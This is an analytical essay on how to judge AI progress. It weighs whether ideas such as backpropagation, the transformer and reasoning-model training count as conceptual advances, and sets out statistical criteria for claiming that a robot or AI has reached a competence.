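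Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (its teacher), makes the accounts even harder to interpret. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training computation, not counting what was used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but outsiders can't always tell how much of a model's training text came from another model.

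Better data can also mean data that resembles the test. If a developer adds thousands of practice questions in a benchmark's format, the model reaches a given score with less computing power, and measured efficiency rises whether or not the model has become more able in general. Tuning also raises measured efficiency. In tests by Wen and colleagues, changing the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast, which adds as much to measured efficiency as a new optimizer that is twice as fast.

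The measure also misses some real inventions. FlashAttention rearranges a transformer's calculations to run faster on the same chips, but the number of operations stays the same, so efficiency per operation doesn't change. Fine-tuning on instructions, which made language models far more useful, doesn't improve the efficiency of the training that comes before it. The growth rate of efficiency can help forecast what a given budget will buy, but identifying new ideas requires looking at what the developers changed.

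## Judging whether a new idea is a conceptual advance

Researchers may know exactly what a developer changed and still disagree about whether the change was a new idea that matters. Constantin's list of major and minor advances gave examples without a rule, and the field has no agreed rule today. Five tests cover most of what people appeal to when they argue about particular cases:

- Mechanism: the idea makes a system work in a different way, instead of changing the value of an existing setting.
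- Transfer: it works in areas that its inventors did not design it for.
- Reach: it makes possible something that failed before at any affordable scale, or it gets more out of each unit of computing power.
- Replacement: it takes over from parts that people used to build by hand.
- Prediction: it leads people to expect results that others do not, and experiments later confirm some of them.

This report proposes the tests of mechanism and transfer as its own synthesis, and they have no published source. The reach test draws on two works. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues that GPT-4 could not have matched o3's scores with any amount of extra computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) observes that new paradigms have proved useful when an old method no longer improved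 efficiently with scale.

The replacement test comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods that use more computation keep overtaking those systems.

The prediction test adapts an idea from the philosophy of science. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) judges whole lines of research instead of single theories. A programme is progressive if each change to its theory predicts an unexpected fact and experiments confirm at least some of these predictions. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust the theory to fit known results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this as a radical revision of Karl Popper's rule for separating science from non-science.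 In AI, the nearest equivalent of a theory is a claim about a technique, such as "networks of this type will keep improving as they grow", rather than the technique itself.

### Backpropagation, the transformer and reasoning models

To improve a neural network, its trainers need to know how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The direct way is to run the network once, then change each parameter slightly in turn and run it again to measure the difference. A single update would take 9,761 runs for the 1989 digit reader, which has 9,760 parameters, and about 175 billion for GPT-3. Backpropagation works backwards through the network and reuses what it has already calculated for the later layers, so it gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs, however large the network is.

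Backpropagation therefore easily passes the tests of mechanism and reach. It also passes the transfer test, since the same procedure trains networks to recognize digits and speech and to play Go. It replaced hand-built parts as well. Sutton recalls that vision researchers once wrote programs to look for features they chose themselves, such as edges and cylinders, all of which deep learning discarded. Whether backpropagation passes the prediction test depends on the date. Its supporters had few surprising successes to point to during the decades when many researchers were sure it had no future, but they had plenty after 2012.

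The transformer's mechanism was only partly new. Earlier translation systems had combined LSTMs with attention, the operation that links words directly. The 2017 design removed the LSTM and kept the attention. Its inventors worked mainly on translation, but other teams soon built general language models on it, such as BERT and GPT, and later used it for images. The transformer also passes the reach test if Gundlach and colleagues are right that its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It replaced little that people had built by hand, because LSTMs already learned from data.

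Its supporters did make the risky prediction that larger transformers would keep improving, when many people expected the gains to slow. After several companies had built their own successors to GPT-3, the essayist Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent".

The newest of the three ideas is reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the AI news site Transformer explains how this training produces a reasoning model. A model that has already learned from text gets a task with a definite answer, such as a program to write or a theorem to prove, and software checks its answer. If the answer is right, training reinforces the behaviour that led to it. If it is wrong, the model adjusts and tries again.

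People disagree about whether this is a new mechanism. The type of reinforcement learning that developers use on language models dates from 1992, as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* points out. But Chollet thought o3 could assemble a new procedure for each new problem, which earlier language models could not do. The evidence on transfer is mixed. The training helped with ARC puzzles as well as mathematics and code, but Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right. The automatic checks replace some human grading, although people have to build the practice environments.

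| Test | Backpropagation | Transformer | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| Transfer | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reach | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with earlier language models |
| Replacement | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Prediction | Only after decades | Yes | Early signs |

### Where the tests disagree

An idea can pass one test and fail another. The Chinchilla recipe fails the mechanism test because it only rebalanced model size and training data, but it passes the reach test because it saved computing power. The neural Turing machine, which Constantin counted as a minor advance, introduced a new mechanism in its memory, but it fails the reach test because the leading language models don't use that memory ten years later.

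The tests conflict in a different way on computer chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, an old technique, and it defeated programs full of human chess knowledge. By Sutton's criterion, that was a major event. Researchers who had written the knowledge-based programs objected that brute force was not a general strategy, or in effect that it failed the transfer test.

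These cases suggest using the mechanism test to decide whether a change is conceptual at all, and the other four to judge how much it matters. By that rule, Chinchilla was an important discovery about how to use a known method, the neural Turing machine was a new idea of little consequence so far, and backpropagation was both new and important. Whether reasoning models are a conceptual advance remains an open question, because the answer depends on how different a mechanism has to be to count as new.

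### The case that something essential is missing

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that claims of progress often assume what they need to prove. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the argument that early success doesn't show a project will eventually succeed, because an unnoticed obstacle may lie ahead. Someone climbing a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky, and better measurement doesn't help, because an altimeter would show steady progress all the way up. Dreyfus also doubted that AI was possible, in which case it would make no sense to speak of approaching it.

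The argument works against anyone who extends a trend without a reason to think that the path leads to the goal. But it doesn't support any particular obstacle, and critics who name one can be wrong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, singled out Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, a limit that faster hardware alone could remove. Dreyfus's criticism of his main target, the attempt to write intelligence down as rules, held up better. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two early schools of AI, one that used logic and one that used statistics and was inspired by neuroscience. Today's systems descend from the statistical school.

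In a February 2017 essay on srconstantin, Constantin described a more precise obstacle. She argued that general intelligence needs statements about all things of a kind, such as "all men are mortal". Probability theory works well for predicting the next case. If 999 men have been mortal, the thousandth probably is too. But assigning a probability to "all men are mortal" requires a list of possible cases, so someone has to decide what counts as a man and how many men there are. The definition of "man" also has to be a concept in her sense, one that still holds when the data changes. Nobody knew how to do this in general, even with full probability models. Since neural networks are simplified versions of those models, she inferred that nobody knew how to do it with neural networks either.

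She added that image recognition had worked because people understood something about images. The design of convolutional networks reflects the fact that natural images are mostly smooth, and it is based partly on the structure of the visual cortex. Similarly, researchers would need to understand concepts before they could train a machine to learn them.

The weak step in the argument is from "nobody can specify it" to "no network will learn it". People reasoned correctly with the word "all" for thousands of years before logicians worked out a formal theory of it. Constantin saw the gap herself, writing that believers in deep learning had to expect networks to work out how to represent objects without anyone understanding how. She said only that she was sceptical.

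#### Skill and the efficiency of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that measuring skill alone leaves out how a system acquired it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person's skill at the game is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers or from vast amounts of practice. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach any level of skill at a given task. Skill at a single task therefore doesn't demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

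Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Without its weights and averages, his formula for a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training does not supply. Priors measure how much of the solution the system contained before it started to learn, and experience measures the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 4.9, dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 for the second. The first is ten times as intelligent on this measure, although a benchmark would give them equal scores.

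The definition explains why a rising score may not impress a critic, but people need not accept it as a full account of intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that such a broad notion reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Another thinks of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. Someone who wants a disease cured will care more about what a system can do than about how much data it needed.

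#### World models and symbols

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, accepts neural networks but doubts that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. Transformer describes his alternative, in which a network would predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the exact words or pixels. A second system would act, observe the consequences and generalise from them. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to develop the approach.

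The best evidence for this view is that people seem to need little experience to learn. The Transformer article's writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, perhaps 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, which Chollet's formula would also count. Waymo's system may also have driven well long before it reached that total. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that people have a more efficient way of learning.

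Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, expects human-level AI to combine deep learning with something else, according to Astral Codex Ten. One candidate is symbolic reasoning. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs to pursue that combination, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. He argues that a model with fixed parameters can only recombine what it has stored, while people keep revising their concepts.

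His company's first demonstration doesn't establish the point. Its system proposed a butterfly-wing structure for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

### Chollet's judgement of o3

Chollet built the first set of ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test adaptation to new tasks. Scaling language models barely raised their scores, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet took this as evidence for his view that language models worked like stores of small programs. He thought a model could fetch and run the program that fitted a prompt, but could not combine programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task.

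In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in ARC Prize's report and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He said o3 had fixed the basic limitation of language models. He thought it searched through possible chains of reasoning, probably using another model to judge them, and so wrote itself a new program in ordinary language for each puzzle.

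François Chollet changed his mind about what systems like o3 could do, but he still maintained that extra computing power would not have brought GPT-4 to o3's level and that further progress would need new ideas. He also denied that o3 was generally intelligent, since it failed some puzzles that people find easy. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of his ARC-AGI test, while a smart person would score over 95%. He said he would accept that general intelligence had arrived once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

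Several facts weaken the evidence that changed his mind. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. Other methods could also solve many of the puzzles. Simple enumeration of possible programs had scored up to 50% years earlier, and a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries scored 81% on a private set. The result shows that o3 could do something earlier language models could not, but it doesn't show that o3's method was the only way to do it.

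o3 was also expensive. A version that used 172 times as much computing power as the cheaper one scored 87.5%, cutting the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. ARC Prize estimated that each puzzle cost about $4,560 with this version, compared with $26 with the cheaper one and $5 for a person. By Chollet's own definition, the money matters less than the experience and built-in knowledge that o3 brought to the puzzles, which outsiders couldn't measure.

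He acknowledged that his account of how o3 worked was a guess. If the gain came mostly from training on problems with checkable answers, the model may not have needed a separate evaluator to guide a search. His general point would still hold, because such training also does more than make GPT-4 larger. But his statement that "architecture is everything" would be wrong, because the change would be in the training, not the network's design.

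### The case that scale and data matter more

Sutton supports his argument with chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers first built their knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and methods that relied on search or learning won once computers were fast enough. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entries based on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more computation. Sutton thinks researchers rely on human knowledge because their projects are short. Over a few years, computing power looks fixed and human knowledge seems the only way to improve, but over a slightly longer period computing power grows enormously.

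Sutton wants researchers to look for better ideas about search and learning, but he opposes ideas about the content of thought, such as how minds represent space or objects. Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, where he associated Sutton's outlook with newer entrants to AI. Vision fits Sutton's argument less well, because he admits that deep networks still build in convolution, which is the human understanding of images that Constantin thought essential.

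Freethink's 2025 essay goes further than Sutton. It lists four breakthroughs behind language models and ties each to a source of data that developers could use at scale for the first time. Deep networks learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, transformers from the text of the internet, chatbots from people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models from software that checks answers. The essay argues that the methods were decades old, and that if nobody had invented the transformer, something else would have learned from the same text. As evidence, it reports that researchers spent about a year adjusting a different design, a state-space model, until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data.

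That comparison shows that the transformer was replaceable, but only after researchers knew what they had to match. If old ingredients made an idea old, backpropagation would not count as new either, because it applies the chain rule of calculus, which is over 300 years old. A source of data becomes useful only when a method can learn from it, and the internet was full of text long before anyone could train a good chatbot on it. Freethink's history even fits Chollet's complaint, because someone who thinks that developers produce skill by adding data will expect each jump in skill to follow a new supply of data.

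Astral Codex Ten accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one would take. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years should last about as long again. In one common form, the chance that the wait exceeds another t years is

T ÷ (T + t).

The transformer appeared nine years before the article, so the chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important idea is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one arrives within three years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which the article dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. The article concludes that even people who expect a new paradigm should take early dates seriously.

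The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer is more than 27 years away, and a 25% chance that the next one comparable to deep learning is more than 48 years away. According to the article, the wait is probably shorter because the field has far more researchers than before. The formula gives only a crude estimate, since it uses a single date and ignores everything else known about the problem. It is more useful as a check on claims that a new paradigm must be far away.

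The article also argues that a new paradigm would not disturb the trend, because if scaling stalled, companies would try existing proposals and progress would resume at the old pace. It claims that leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives until scaling stalls, but Transformer reports that OpenAI has already hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. *Foom & Doom 1* challenges the assumption about pace. It argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered, with the human brain as proof that it exists, and that a system built on it would need very little computing power to train. In that case, the new paradigm would start well above the old trend.

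### Smooth scores and abrupt changes of design

People who see steady progress and people who see breakthroughs may both be right, because the first group is describing benchmark scores and the second is describing designs. A new design usually starts out worse than the old one, which has had years of improvement. Its supporters work on it while nearly everyone else uses the old design, and people switch when it becomes slightly better. Benchmark scores therefore don't jump when people switch, even if the two designs have almost nothing in common.

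Suppose an old method scores 100 on some open-ended measure and improves by 10% a year, while a new one starts at 20 and improves by 60%. After four years the old method scores 146 and the new one 131. A year later the new one leads by 210 to 161. The best available score has gone 100, 110, 121, 133, 146, 210, 336. It bends upwards but never grows faster than the new method itself, and the ImageNet record looks the same around 2012. If the new method improved only a little faster than the old one, the bend would be hard to see.

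Giraffe, the chess engine that learned to judge positions, was at the early stage of this process in 2015. A forecaster who watched only the best engines' ratings would have had no reason to notice it. Smooth progress is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ideas have stayed the same. A new idea may not produce a visible jump, although it does if the design works far better than earlier ones from the start, as nuclear weapons did.

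### Grading Constantin's forecast

Constantin predicted that reaching human-level AI within roughly the next hundred years would take a conceptual breakthrough. She also thought it very unlikely that such AI could arrive without even minor advances. People still dispute whether any system qualifies as human-level. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recently said there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

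Her claim about minor advances looks right so far. The transformer appeared four months after her essay, and nearly all later progress in language models has depended on it. As a type of network, it belongs with LSTMs and convolutional networks on her scale. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning may also be a minor advance, since it combines old ideas and its gains transfer unevenly. It is harder to place because her list contains no training method smaller than backpropagation.

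The claim about a breakthrough is unresolved, partly because of how she worded it. She explained "breakthrough" by listing major and minor advances together. If minor ones count, she will probably be right, because no developer is likely to reach human-level AI with a 2017 design. If only major ones count, human-level AI built from transformers and reinforcement learning would refute her forecast, because no advance since 2017 is clearly as major as backpropagation.

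Her conclusion has held up better than her reasons. She doubted that networks would come to represent objects without help from people who understood how to do it. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. According to Transformer, activity inside the model came to represent the board, and the model used this representation to play. A later experiment gives her some support. Transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible routes. Networks can evidently form something like a concept unaided, but a high score doesn't guarantee that they have.

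Mathematics tests her argument more directly, because a theorem is usually a statement about all things of a kind. In 2023 Mark Srednicki, a commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog, proposed testing whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone, but a model could pass by remembering a published proof. Solving an open problem is better evidence, provided that nobody had already published an overlooked solution. Software can also check a formal proof line by line, so the judgment doesn't depend on how convincing the text sounds.

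AI proofs of open statements count heavily against the idea that networks cannot reason with the word "all" until researchers have a theory of concepts. They are much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI needs another breakthrough. Mathematics suits the present training method unusually well because software can check the answers, which it cannot do for most valuable work. A proof may also combine known techniques in a new way without introducing a concept that mathematicians then use elsewhere. A new definition or theory that other people adopted would be stronger evidence against Cao's claim that language models only recombine what they have stored.

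Constantin deserves some credit for suggesting that program induction, in which a system works out a program from examples, might lead to machines with concepts. If Chollet described o3 correctly, it was a form of program induction. Constantin also named differentiable computing, which includes neural Turing machines, but it has mattered much less.

### What an observer could have known

An idea's importance is easy to see afterwards. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in 1974, 38 years before AlexNet. The transformer came five years before ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up, according to Astral Codex Ten. François Chollet recognised the importance of reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. These shrinking intervals don't establish that people now spot advances faster, because an idea from 2024 can be on this list only if people recognised it quickly. The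 list leaves out any recent idea whose importance won't be clear until 2045.

Experts had little basis for predicting what neural networks would do. In *On being wrong about AI*, a post from December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits that he failed to foresee it and says that he still knows of no principle from which he should have predicted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected dramatic progress, but from the discovery of some revolutionary key, not from scaling. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Ernie Davis wrote that he had not foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or even 2019, two years after the transformer was introduced. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of 2010 seemed to rule out such progress.

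Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should produce something far better than existing ones. He assumed that experts had a good reason for not trying. An attempt then might have failed, since they lacked the transformer and most of the computing power needed, but his recollection suggests that the central idea was available to an outsider.

Aaronson thinks his real mistake was how he handled ignorance. He had said that human-level AI might take thousands of years, believing this expressed complete uncertainty. In practice, he demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and treated continuity as the safe guess. Someone who sees no sign of a new idea can make the same mistake by concluding that none is coming.

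Some of the five tests can be applied much earlier than others. A specialist can judge the mechanism as soon as a paper appears. Within a year or two, other teams can try the idea in new areas and measure its return on computing power at small scale, although small-scale tests may miss an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grows with size. Replacement and confirmed predictions can take decades. In February 2017, Constantin had little more than the mechanism by which to judge neural Turing machines. The mechanism was new, so she put them on the same level as LSTMs.

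## Setting the criteria for saying that a competence has been reached

It can take decades to find out whether an idea matters, but people can settle much sooner whether a machine does a particular job, as long as they have agreed on what would count. A video of a robot folding a shirt shows only that it folded that shirt. Whether robots "can do laundry" depends on whose laundry it is, how often they succeed and how much help they get. People who never wrote down these criteria can argue about it for years.

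In 2023 Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, proposed a more definite test in *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*. A robot must enter a random house and do the laundry, then repeat this in several different houses. It can have about as much help as a house-sitter would get, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are kept. His revised essay, *Toward Better AI Milestones*, published in Second Thoughts, adds that the house must be someone's actual home, which neither the robot nor its developers have seen. The test is more precise than most milestones, but it doesn't set an exact number of houses or a time limit.

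### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion specifies the operating domain, the tasks, the disturbances, the permitted human help, the required reliability, the standard of comparison, the resources allowed and who runs the test. Writing them down in that order helps, because later choices depend on earlier ones.

The operating domain is the stated range of places, conditions and tasks for which someone claims the competence. The main choice is how wide to make it. Whatever the width, the description should be specific enough for a tester to draw a sample. A tester can pick random addresses from "occupied homes in Ohio" but not from "realistic home environments", so with the second description the developer chooses the rooms. If nobody states the domain, people can disagree about whether the competence has been reached and both sides can be right. According to Understanding AI's *Why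 humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), Waymo runs driverless taxis in 11 cities, yet nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Whether self-driving has been achieved depends on whether people mean a taxi service in some cities or a car anyone can buy.

For each task, the criterion needs a starting state, a finishing state and a rule for partial success. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of what robots can do, Rivière and Denain (2026) require that a PC boot after a robot connects its cables. Without a finishing state, testers may give credit for the right movements instead of the result. Readers told the roboticist Benjie Holson, who sets household challenges for robots, that robots in his cleaning tasks seemed to be just waving the sponge around. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, he therefore added a ketchup spill that the robot must clean off the counter without leaving residue.

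Disturbances are the things that vary or go wrong during a test, such as dim light, a child in the way or a washing machine with unfamiliar buttons. Listing them in advance keeps a developer from leaving them all out and a critic from always adding another. Understanding AI reports that a change of lighting was enough to make many past demonstrations fail. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told the publication that his company had basically solved the problem of new backgrounds, but that a backpack with buckles would be hard for a robot that had learned to pack one with a zip.

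People can help a robot before a test by training it for the site, or during the test by advising it, rescuing it or steering it remotely. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under remote control. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but Rivière and Denain note that many unusual cases needed a remote operator. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, Galbot must train its robot for about five minutes on each new product. A business might accept any of this help, but if the criterion doesn't limit it and the testers don't count it, a robot may have a record without failures only because somebody stepped in each time.

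Required reliability is the success rate the system must reach. Without a figure, "can" may mean anything from "did it once" to "almost never fails". The right figure depends on the job. Rivière and Denain require over 99% for picking warehouse items, but think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability could open up a large consumer market. With a single rate, a badly folded towel and a kitchen fire also count as equal failures, so dangerous failures need a separate, much stricter limit.

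Anyone claiming "human-level" ability needs to specify which people the machine is being compared with and what conditions they worked under. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes a comparison of ChatGPT with physicians in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. The physicians had been replying to strangers on Reddit, so the result is weak evidence of what patients hear in a clinic. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies*, call for the human side of such studies to be as rigorous as the machine side. The human standard can also be set too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation".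 Where a job has a natural pass mark, such as a clean counter, the criterion may not need a human standard.

The criterion should limit resources such as time, money, training data and the number of attempts. Without limits, a developer can often succeed by spending more, as OpenAI did with o3 on the ARC puzzles. The limits should depend on how the system will be used. A robot that takes five times as long as a person to fold the washing is still useful if the owner is at work, but a robot that slow would be no use for catching a falling glass.

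Finally, a developer who chooses the houses, runs the trials and reports the results can stop after a lucky run. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials in a row without a failure. Over ten sessions of 20 trials, it has a 73% chance of at least one perfect session, and the developer could publish only that one. An outside tester should choose the sample of houses after the developer has finished changing the system, fix the number of trials beforehand and report every trial.

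### How many trials a claim needs

Even an honest perfect record supports less than people tend to think. Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a perfect record unlikely, so testers can rule out failure rates that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

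(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot succeeds in all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 20 successes in 20 trials, this gives 15%. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), gives 13.9%, so the record supports a claim of only about 86% reliability. The robot may be much better than that, but one that fails one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

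| Trials, all successful | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Each extra nine in the claim, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, requires about ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

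High reliability matters because failures accumulate. A system that succeeds at each job with probability r has a probability of rᵏ of completing k jobs without a failure. With a 99% success rate, that probability is 90% for ten jobs and 37% for a hundred. Rivière and Denain describe a report from the company DYNA Robotics that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention, which amounts to about five failures. A household robot that was equally reliable at everything and did 20 jobs a day would have a 43% chance of getting through a week without a failure, and would fail about 44 times a year. At 99.9%, the chance of a week without a failure rises to 87%, with about seven failures a year.

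The formula applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. Twenty loads of washing in one house count as 20 trials for estimating how reliably the robot works there, but as only one trial for estimating how many houses it can work in. If the robot would fail next door because the stairs are too narrow, more loads in the first house would not reveal it. By the same formula, success in one house supports only the claim that the robot would succeed in at least 5% of houses. If Newman's "several" means five, success in all five raises that minimum to 55%. Raising it to 90% requires success in all of 29 houses.

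An average can also hide a group of hard cases. Suppose 95% of a robot's jobs take place in good light, where it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and 5% in dim light, where it succeeds half the time. Its overall reliability is 97.4%. In a random sample of 20 jobs, there is a 36% chance that none are in dim light and a 59% chance that the robot succeeds at all of them. Yet a family that does its washing in dim light in the evening would see the robot fail about half the time.

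Rivière and Denain report that robots from the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, but harder items such as jeans with 75% success. The average could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of items. It is safer to set a minimum success rate for each important condition and run enough trials in each. Supporting a claim of 95% success in both good light and dim light takes 59 trials in each without a failure. A tester who also wants to know how well the robot does in ordinary use can weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

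Some failures appear only after long use. Agility Robotics, which makes walking robots for warehouses, found that some of its machines had begun to collapse when they crouched. Its chief technology officer told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until crouching disconnected a cable. The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so no number of short trials on new robots would have revealed it.

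### Fair comparisons between people and machines

When a criterion does refer to people, the test has to be fair to both people and machines. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes its method from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall but to lack the motor control to act on that knowledge. Firestone calls this underlying knowledge "competence", a narrower meaning than the reliable ability that a buyer cares about. He proposes three conditions for comparing people and machines.

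The first is to give the machine the limits that people have. Image software reads every pixel in a file, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. So when small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, make the software mistake one object for another, those mistakes don't by themselves show that it sees in a completely different way, as many researchers concluded. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

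The second condition is to test people under the same limits as the machine. Image software may label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the software has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "grey bars". When Zhou and Firestone had participants choose from the same kind of list, the participants picked the machine's label more often than chance.

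Giving both sides of a comparison the same task can be unfair, so the third condition is to adapt the task to each side. Psychologists reward children with stickers and rats with water, because a rat won't work for stickers. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the patch shrank below a certain size. The accuracy of image networks fell gradually, which suggested a basic difference between people and networks. But the researchers had chosen the patches that worked best for people. When Funke and colleagues used patches chosen for the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

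These cases all correct an underestimate of the machine, but the same conditions also guard against overestimates. Firestone notes that programs that beat experts at video games could often see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person. Winning with those advantages doesn't show better strategy, and a tester can remove them.

A difference that remains after a fair test is more likely to be real. Firestone's example is a study by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether one shape was inside another, but were at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. Poor perception of the shapes didn't explain this failure, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The result applies to networks of that period and type. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024)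 discusses fair comparison for language models.

For robots, the second condition suggests a control in which a person steers the same robot remotely, with the same clumsy gripper and lack of touch. If the person also fails, the hardware is probably at fault. If the person succeeds, the problem is probably in the controlling software. A household, though, needs the whole machine to work. As with the dispute over harnesses, the fair comparison depends on whether the claim is about the software or the whole machine.

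The third condition is the easiest to abuse, since someone can adapt a task until it no longer requires the ability in question. Physical Intelligence's robot could not peel an orange with its gripper, so the team gave it a tool. That would be a reasonable adaptation if the aim were just to peel the orange, but the challenge was meant to test fingertips, and the company did not count the result as a success.

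### Newman's requirements and Brooks's dates

Newman wants a good milestone to meet four requirements:

- People can evaluate it easily and without ambiguity.
- It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
- It measures the thing of interest directly, instead of something easier that goes with it in people.
- Nobody can meet it by a fluke or trick, which he calls a degenerate solution.

The bar exam fails the third requirement. A person who passes can probably remember a client's case and stick to the facts, but GPT-4 passed without being able to do either reliably. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book from 1984, shows why Newman added the fourth. A simple program called Racter wrote it, so the criterion "an AI publishes a book" was met about 40 years ago, but he points out that the text was interesting only because a computer had produced it.

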